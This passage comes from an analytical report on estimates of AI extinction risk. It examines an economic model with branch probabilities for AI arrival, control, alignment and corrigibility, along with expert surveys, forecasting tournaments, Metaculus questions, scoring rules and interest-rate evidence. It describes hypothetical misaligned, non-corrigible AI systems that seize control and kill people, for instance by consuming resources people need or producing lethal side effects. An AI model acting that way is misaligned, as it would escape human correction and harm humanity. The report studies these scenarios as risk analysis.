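None of these people supplied the branch probabilities. Growiec and Prettner state that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet elicited expert estimates of $p_1$ to $p_4$, and that readers shouldn't attribute the numbers to the people named. Many different sets of four numbers give the same product, so matching a person's total is very weak evidence that the four numbers reflect that person's views. Carlsmith published probabilities for his premises, but he divided the problem differently, so his numbers can't simply be used as $p_1$ to $p_4$.

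The table still shows how much a total can obscure. Musk's p(doom) is 40 times the superforecasters', but their rows are identical once AI is in control. If the superforecasters really thought this way, their tiny total would reflect doubt that AI will arrive and take control, and would offer little comfort to anyone living in a machine-dominated economy. Which of the last two columns applies to such an economy depends on whether humans keep making the top decisions. Growiec and Prettner think competition makes that hard to sustain, because full automation includes the work of managers, generals and politicians.

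In this model, an AI is aligned only if its goals are compatible with the welfare of humanity as a whole, so faithfully obeying its owner isn't enough. Duvenaud argues that obedient AI systems working for competing firms and states could still push people aside, and in this model that outcome would count towards $p_3$.

### When doom comes

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways an AI in control could fail, which differ in timing. An AI that doesn't care about people uses the energy and materials they need, and they die at once. One with too narrow a goal might leave out something vital, such as fresh water or breathable air, and people die when the AI finds a way to meet its goal without providing it. One with too wide a goal might produce something lethal to people, such as bacteria that make energy efficiently. Rapid growth might build up dangers that the AI ignores, from pollutants to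 the loss of human purpose. Or the AI might stop working, leaving people with machines they can't run.

In their welfare calculations, Growiec and Prettner assume that misaligned AI causes extinction immediately and, in their main examples of non-corrigible AI, that doom comes after 50 years. So if control passes as soon as AI arrives, only $p_2p_3$ counts towards the risk in the first decade. That lowers the risk from 68% to 36% in the Hinton row and from 20% to 9% in the Amodei row. These figures are upper limits on early extinction if some misaligned AI systems spare people or take longer to kill them.

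Mounting side effects put even more of the danger later. In one version of the model, the yearly hazard rises in a straight line from zero as the economy grows. If $g$ is the growth rate and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, the chance of surviving $t$ years and the expected time to extinction are

$$M(t) = e^{-\varepsilon g t^2/2}, \qquad ET = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\varepsilon g}}$$

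Growiec and Prettner conclude that AI without guaranteed alignment and corrigibility would probably cut humanity's expected lifespan to mere decades. They could be right even if the first decade were fairly safe. If humanity's expected lifespan were 50 years, its chance of surviving the first ten would be 82% under a constant annual risk, but it could be 97% if the risk started low and rose later.

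### How much risk would be worth taking

Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for all humanity should accept in exchange for faster growth. They don't predict the true p(doom). The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, written $\theta$. With growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction at $\theta = 1$, 0.28% at $\theta = 1.5$, and about 0.001% at $\theta = 2$. One passage gives 0.0028% for the middle case, but the table and the discussion give 0.28%. At $\theta = 1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so enough growth can make up for a large chance of death. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and people already near it have little to gain. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find them, but they warn that attitudes to personal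 risk may not carry over to the extinction of humanity.

The 0.28% also depends on how near the ceiling people already are. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which people die, as if a person could live on roughly a dollar a year. If it were 50 times that level, the same formula would give acceptable risks of about 68%, 9% and 1% for the three values of $\theta$. Risk aversion would still matter a great deal, but the planner with $\theta = 1.5$ would accept about 30 times as much risk as before. Because the model compares growth under AI control with growth under human control, the figures to check against these limits are in the last column of the table. At 0.28%, the planner would refuse the gamble on the numbers in every row, including LeCun's. Raising the limit to 9% would change the decision only for the LeCun row.

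## Surveys of AI researchers and AI safety leaders

Growiec and Prettner chose their own branch probabilities because, as far as they knew, nobody had asked experts to estimate them. Several groups have asked experts the cruder question of how likely AI is to lead to extinction or something comparable. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about such outcomes four times since 2016.

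For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question.

### One disaster, several wordings

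AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all respondents also answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will exist and divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (the example given was human extinction).

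| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

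The question about loss of control drew higher answers than the general question about AI advances. It should have drawn lower ones, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the disaster. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction (20.5% for loss of control against 15.7% for the general question).

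One possible cause is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Mentioning loss of control gives respondents a story to picture. Another is that some respondents thought they were being asked how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control advanced AI. Their answers would then be consistent, since the risk given loss of control can be much higher than the total risk.

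The question about high-level machine intelligence assumes that the machines will arrive, which should raise the estimated risk, yet its mean is the lowest of the four. The format may explain this, because respondents had to divide 100% among several outcomes and could raise one only by lowering others. The hundred-year limit, by contrast, hardly changed the answers. If the same people had answered with and without it, their answers would imply that almost nine-tenths of all the risk falls within the next century.

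### How the median doubled

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%. Of these people, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

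The doubling makes the change in opinion look larger than it was, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5%, 10% or 20%. The median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents choose 10% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% did so, depending on the wording. The median could therefore double if fewer than one researcher in ten moved from 5% to 10%. Small shifts could also change the difference between medians in the 2023 table. If 2% of the people who answered the question about loss of control had chosen 5% instead of 10%, the median for that question would have dropped below 10%.

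The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gives very high answers. If ten researchers answered 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.9%, close to the real results for 2023, and the two most pessimistic researchers would account for 71% of the mean. Neither number represents a consensus. The median describes a researcher in the middle of the group, while the mean suits someone who trusts every respondent equally, because it is the risk they would accept on average if they adopted the view of a respondent picked at random.

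These answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In December 2024, when AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower one and 34% a faster one. The two surveys may differ in their samples and methods, so comparing them can't measure a change of opinion, but it would be unwise to treat the 2024 numbers as current opinion.

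### The researchers who didn't reply

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, compared with 15% the year before. It kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. Of those respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. Among all the invited researchers, the share could be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%, depending on how those who didn't reply would have answered. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the field as a whole unless those who replied resemble those who didn't.

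Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the resemblance is close enough. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people wouldn't have known that extinction would come up, and AI Impacts paid respondents to attract those with no strong interest in the subject. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so very few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

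Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to fill in a long survey to raise the alarm about it, so an influx of worried researchers can't explain the result. But their 5% is also weaker evidence about the risk itself, because people who have barely thought about a question have little special insight into it.

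Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. The 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts uses to compile its list.

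Interviews can reach some people whom surveys miss, but they have worse selection bias. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented.

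### Whether 5% means 5%

Most people have little practice with small probabilities and may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others (2023) in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the other participants' by a factor of nearly a million.

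Grace doubts that this affects her results much. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many other respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they were sincere while those who answered 5% meant a far smaller risk. People who have thought a lot about advanced AI have presumably come across other rare risks, yet they give similar or slightly higher numbers.

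This is good evidence against the claim that respondents who answer 5% really mean something like one in a million. It is weaker evidence that they have a settled number in mind. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most graduates, but judging by its published results, AI Impacts has not tried the lightning version on them.

Researchers who put the risk at 5% may also worry more about something else. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a very powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers may think misinformation is less harmful than extinction but far more likely.

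### The Summit on Existential Security

People who work full-time on existential risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers do. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers shared, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The lowest answer equalled the median estimate from AI researchers in 2023.

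Part of the difference comes from the question, which covers every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. AI Impacts also asked about disempowerment similar to extinction in permanence and severity, whereas the Summit's question required only that it be permanent, so attendees had to decide how severe it must be.

Respondents viewed the loss of human control differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which humans lose control and few or none of their values survive, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shared those values. A third wouldn't call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no present-day humans were around. A fourth wondered how much control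 most people have over their time even today.

Two attendees could therefore agree on the probability of every outcome and still give very different answers. Suppose both expect a 5% chance of extinction and a 30% chance that AI systems run the world while people live comfortably. If only one of them counts the second outcome, their answers would be 35% and 5%.

Readers of the published results also argued about who had attended. One critic wrote that the organisers had selected people whose views fit a particular circle, centred on effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and on two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He thought this circle accounted for perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also objected that attendees had read memos by some of the circle's most prominent members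 before answering, and that the survey therefore partly measured how persuasive the memos were.

An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group, as expected at an event about existential risk, but thought the critic had exaggerated the memos' influence, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another critic listed five other groups with their own views: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads; the campaign group Pause AI; academic machine learning; people who study the social and political side of AI safety; and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

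A broader guest list could have moved the median either way, because more people from MIRI would probably have raised it and more academics would probably have lowered it. Low estimates are also underrepresented because people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, so they rarely become leaders in it. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation between expected date and risk was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

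### An audience at Harvard

Selection had an even larger effect at a public talk at Harvard University in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered the general AI Impacts question before and after hearing Soares argue that advanced AI threatens to wipe out humanity. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

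About 180 people attended the event, and Kestin and Soares could match before-and-after answers for 89 of them. The mean estimate among those 89 rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards. The AI researchers' mean answer to nearly the same question in 2023 was 16.2%.

People who attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to be worried already, but Kestin and Soares also changed the question in two ways. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds of takeover rests on a similar assumption. They also asked people to choose from seven ranges instead of writing a number, and the analysis treats each answer as the midpoint of its range. Someone who would have written 5% could therefore choose "5–20%" and count as 12.5%. Four of the seven ranges covered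 probabilities of 40% or more, which may have made high answers seem normal.

Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The effect depended strongly on how much people already knew.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
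| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall in the experts' estimates means little because it comes from only two people. No comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk, and some people may have felt they ought to report more concern after hearing a speaker urge it. Still, newcomers' estimates rose by about 12 points after an hour of argument, more than twice the median estimate of AI researchers in 2023. A person's first answer to such a question seems to depend heavily on which arguments they heard most recently, which is a reason to be wary of surveys of people who have thought little about the subject.

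### From these answers to the first years

None of these surveys included a question about how likely people are to survive the first years after machines take over most work. Some of the AI Impacts questions have no deadline, and others cover the hundred years after the survey. The Summit's question covered the period to 2100, and the Harvard one had no deadline. All of them combine extinction with outcomes that people could survive, and Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total.

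The AI Impacts questions about extinction don't assume that the transition happens. If the transition accounts for all the danger and has a 90% chance of coming within the next hundred years, the mean of 14.4% implies a 16% risk given the transition. If it has a 50% chance, the implied risk is 29%.

The surveys support either choice, because researchers give very different dates for what seems to be nearly the same event. In 2023 they gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the date for every *occupation* at 2116, at the same odds. By December 2024 the two dates had moved to 2042 and 2098, 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap, though they suggest that respondents may think of occupations as involving more physical work, or may answer about when firms will adopt the machines instead of when the machines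 could do the job.

The Summit's attendees gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. If their 25% risk were spread evenly from 2033 to 2100, the risk in the first ten years would be about 4%. If the danger came mostly at the start, the risk in those ten years would be close to the full 25%.

Surveys with short deadlines tend to ask about much milder events. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, about one person in 8,000 worldwide, or a financial loss of $100 billion, less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

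AI Impacts asked about the speed of technological progress in the first two years after high-level machine intelligence, but not about human survival. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance that progress would become dramatically faster within two years, and 80% within thirty. The median estimates for AI becoming vastly better than humans were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. A researcher who shared these views and thought that only vastly superior AI could wipe out humanity would put most of the danger after the first two years. Cappelen and colleagues think human-level systems could also do it, in which case the danger could begin immediately.

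## Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

Unlike the surveys of AI researchers and safety leaders, forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, and some also let participants argue with each other and revise their forecasts. The largest tournament about threats to humanity is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general.

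### How the tournament worked

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then discussed them online in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could change their answers. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of argument. Finally, the merged teams saw each other's forecasts and reasoning, and everyone could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

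The Institute promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For later years, it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians:

| Forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
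| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is almost eight times the superforecasters'. But judging by the medians, both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors, with about one in four ending in extinction for the experts and about one in six for the superforecasters.

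Many participants thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes who need nothing from the rest of the world. An AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI could kill them anyway by making the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. In Greenblatt's scenario, industry boils the oceans, which would also kill the tribes.

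The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Despite their low estimate, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks, as did the experts.

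### The forecasts that assume AGI

All the forecasts in the table run to a calendar date, so they mix the danger of AGI with uncertainty about when it will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute separated the two by asking participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. Its definition of AGI was close to a machine-dominated economy, requiring that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour or had transformed the economy just as profoundly.

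| Median forecast of extinction | 78 superforecasters | 21–23 experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, without assuming AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arises by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arises by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The top row gives the tournament forecasts of the people who answered the later survey, so it differs a little from the medians for all participants. The questions about AGI didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. But superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% without assuming AGI, so if they had read these questions as covering all causes, they would have had to think AGI made no difference to the total. Most of them probably answered about extinction caused by AI, and Hadshar treats the answers that way.

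If AGI arises in 2070, the forecast to 2100 covers the 30 years that follow, or more if AGI arises sooner. Spread evenly over 30 years, the superforecasters' 1% risk comes to about 0.3% in the first ten years and the experts' 6% to about 2%. Even if all the risk fell in those ten years, humanity's chance of surviving them would be 99% on the superforecasters' median and 94% on the experts'. The experts seem to have expected most of the danger before 2100, while the superforecasters put two-thirds of theirs in the century after 2100, which fits a slow danger better than a sudden one.

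### Four months without agreement

The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. Forecasters risk little embarrassment when they predict events decades away, and the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run.

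The tournament's format may also help explain why few participants changed their minds. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one early forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to find the source of the disagreements. The tournament therefore shows that written argument between strangers changed few minds, but it doesn't show that nothing would. The Institute later organised a more structured debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters.

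A commenter also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who finished may have been unusually interested in existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Like the guests at the Summit on Existential Security, the experts weren't a random sample of people who know about AI.

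### Individual answers and their average

The medians conceal an enormous spread. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, converts each participant's forecast into a constant yearly risk for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. It leaves out seven participants who put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the rest, the 95th percentile was 0.593% a year, which adds up to

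$$1-(1-0.00593)^{78} \approx 37\%$$

by 2100. The 5th percentile was about 1.2 in 100 million a year, or roughly one in a million over the whole period. Even without the most extreme tenth of the answers, the highest forecast was nearly 400,000 times the lowest.

With a spread like this, the choice of average matters a great deal. The arithmetic mean of the yearly risks comes to about 9% over the 78 years, the median to 1%, and the geometric mean to 0.4%. As in the AI Impacts surveys, a few very high answers pull up the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is instead too sensitive to very low answers. If nine people answer 1% and a tenth switches from 0.1% to one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean barely moves, from 0.91% to 0.90%, but the geometric mean falls from 0.8% to 0.1%. Hardly anyone has an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a thousand and one in a trillion, so it seems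 wrong for that switch to cut the group's estimate by seven-eighths. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else said.

Neither kind of extreme answer moves the median much, and the Institute uses medians in its main results. On questions that have since resolved, the participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. This is a good reason to use medians for ordinary questions, where people's errors tend to cancel out, but a weaker one when a minority sees a danger that the majority doesn't, because the median stays the same however high the minority's forecasts are.

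The confidence interval around the median can also mislead. For superforecasters' estimates of total extinction risk, the upper end of the 95% interval was only about twice the lower end. As a commenter explained, the interval describes uncertainty about what the median superforecaster would say. It doesn't include that forecaster's own uncertainty or the chance that superforecasters as a group are wrong.

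### Rewarding people for predicting other forecasts

Because few people would want to wait until 2100 for a prize, the Institute used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to the actual forecasts. The hope is that participants who don't know what other careful people will conclude can do no better than to look for the right answer themselves.

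People who scored well tended to see less risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16 people) gave a median estimate of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that fifth was only five people.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't show that the lower numbers are more accurate, because it compares a prediction with other people's opinions. If those opinions are wrong, someone can predict them perfectly and still be wrong about extinction. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, since both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other for years.

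Low forecasters could also score well at predicting the superforecasters' median without any special knowledge, if everyone simply assumed that the typical superforecaster agreed with them. A participant who puts the risk at 0.1% would then miss the true median by about 0.3 percentage points, while one who puts it at 30% would miss by almost 30. If errors count in percentage points, the second participant scores very badly. Karger and colleagues found that people strongly worried about AI did overestimate how high others' long-range forecasts would be, but this doesn't show that their own forecasts about AI were wrong.

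Some evidence links high reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions. Nobody knows whether the link holds for questions that take decades to resolve.

### Checking the short-range forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to each outcome that occurred. The first three rows cover tests of AI in competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

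| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too slow to expect some changes, but they were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

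Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. People who did well on the resolved questions gave similar estimates of existential risk to those who did badly.

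That last result removes one of the main reasons for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38%, their better record. It doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right either. The experts were less surprised by AI progress, but only on a handful of questions, which were about how fast AI improves, not whether it would kill people. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety had both done well in a blogger's yearly contests, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he agreed with them.

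Superforecasters who now expect AGI much sooner should raise their estimates, but the survey about AGI suggests the increase would be limited. Even when they assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate was only 1%. That assumption narrows the gap between the two groups from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of their disagreement is about what AGI would do once it arrived.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

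### Percentages or odds

A forecast of 0.0001% is a one-in-a-million chance, and people who give such numbers have rarely been able to test them. In the lightning experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, a follow-up to this tournament, the median forecast for AI causing extinction by 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds.

The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the examples of rare events, so it can't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't show which answer is better. Percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and a list that includes a 1-in-10-million event may draw them towards numbers that are far too small.

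An employee of the Institute, speaking for himself, expected the tournament's own participants to be less affected, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had settled views. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand instead of nearly a million, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. However, the superforecasters gave 0.0001% for 2030, so they were clearly willing to write very small percentages and probably weren't just avoiding them when they gave 0.38% for 2100.

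### Five years after AGI

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and update it as often as they like. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), which a user posted in July 2024, is the question closest to the subject of this report. It covers the five years after AGI and is about extinction, not loss of control. Its wording doesn't restrict the cause. The question closes on 1 January 2036, which leaves five full years only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031.

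In October 2024, Metaculus' page for the question showed 70 forecasters with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. The median implies a 99% chance of surviving the five years, and the mean implies about 87%. A small minority of pessimists is enough to produce that gap. For example, if 61 people had answered 1% and nine had answered 95%, the median would be 1% and the mean 13.1%. Neither average shows whether the people who gave high answers had thought hard about the question.

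By October 2025 the number of forecasters had doubled to 142, and the community forecast was 2%. The site showed the later figure only as a whole number, so the forecast could have risen from 1.0% to only about 1.5%.

On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI reduces the human population below 5,000 before 2100. If AGI is nearly certain to arrive well before then, the two forecasts together imply that almost all of this century's extinction risk from AI falls in the first five years after AGI. But different people answered the two questions, and rounding could hide a large difference between the forecasts. The superforecasters, by contrast, put more risk after 2100 than before it. On a third Metaculus question, the median forecast for when the last human would die, if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300, was February 2046.

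### Why a correct prediction of extinction earns nothing

Tournaments and prediction sites try to make honesty the best policy with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they really believe. The best-known example, the Brier score, is a penalty. Let $p$ be the forecast, and let $x$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is $(p-x)^2$. A forecaster who really believes that the event has probability $q$ expects a penalty of

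$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

She can't change the last term, $q(1-q)$. The other term is zero when $p = q$ and grows if she exaggerates in either direction, so she does best by reporting her true belief.

This breaks down for extinction. If everyone dies, nobody hands out the penalty for having said 1%, or the prize for having said 99%. The $q(1-p)^2$ disappears, and the penalty she can expect to suffer is only

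$$(1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest at $p=0$, whatever she believes. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely would still get her best score by forecasting zero. If she tells the truth and humanity survives, she looks foolish, and if humanity doesn't survive, she gets no credit.

Forecasters may well be honest anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* argues that the tournament mostly asked people with good track records for their honest impressions, and that at some point one has to trust them. It also argues that the probabilities are too low for anyone to adjust an answer for the sake of the reward. If humanity survives to 2100, the Brier penalty is 0.0009 for forecasting a 3% chance of extinction and 0.00002 for forecasting 0.4%. Survival would also be poor evidence about which forecast was right, since the two forecasts put its probability at 97% and 99.6%.

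In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to questions like this, where the stakes are extreme, feedback is slow and good early signs are hard to find. Nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction, so the Institute designed reciprocal scoring partly to reward forecasters before the outcome is known.

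### What interest rates might reveal

Another solution is to pay the pessimist first. An optimist gives her $100 now, and she repays more in ten years if they are both still alive. If she is sure that humanity will survive, she should pay no more than the normal rate of interest. The more she doubts it, the more she should be willing to promise, because she thinks she is less likely to be alive when the debt is due.

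The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to whole bond markets in 2023. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

$$r \approx \rho + h + \theta g$$

Here $\rho$ is people's ordinary impatience, $h$ is the yearly risk of extinction and $g$ is the expected growth of consumption. As in Growiec and Prettner's model, $\theta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who expect to die soon or become far richer soon have little reason to save, so they lend less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. Because long-term real rates were low in 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI, good or bad, in the next few decades.

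Real interest rates are much better evidence about expected growth than about expected extinction risk. If investors expected consumption to grow by 30% a year and $\theta$ were 1, real rates would be above 30%. But a 10% risk of extinction over ten years, or about 1% a year, would add only about one percentage point, and rates move by that much for many other reasons. Low rates are therefore some evidence against an imminent machine-dominated economy with explosive growth, but very weak evidence about whether people would survive one.

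The main objection is that markets may be wrong. Prices reflect an expectation only if investors with enough money hold it and act on it, and few investors may have given extinction much thought. Those who expect it can benefit by borrowing and spending beforehand, but banks limit how much they can borrow. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that these investors can also bet that long-term interest rates will rise. That bet makes money once other investors come to share their view, even if extinction never happens, but it loses money until then.

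## Whether subjective probabilities of extinction should be used at all

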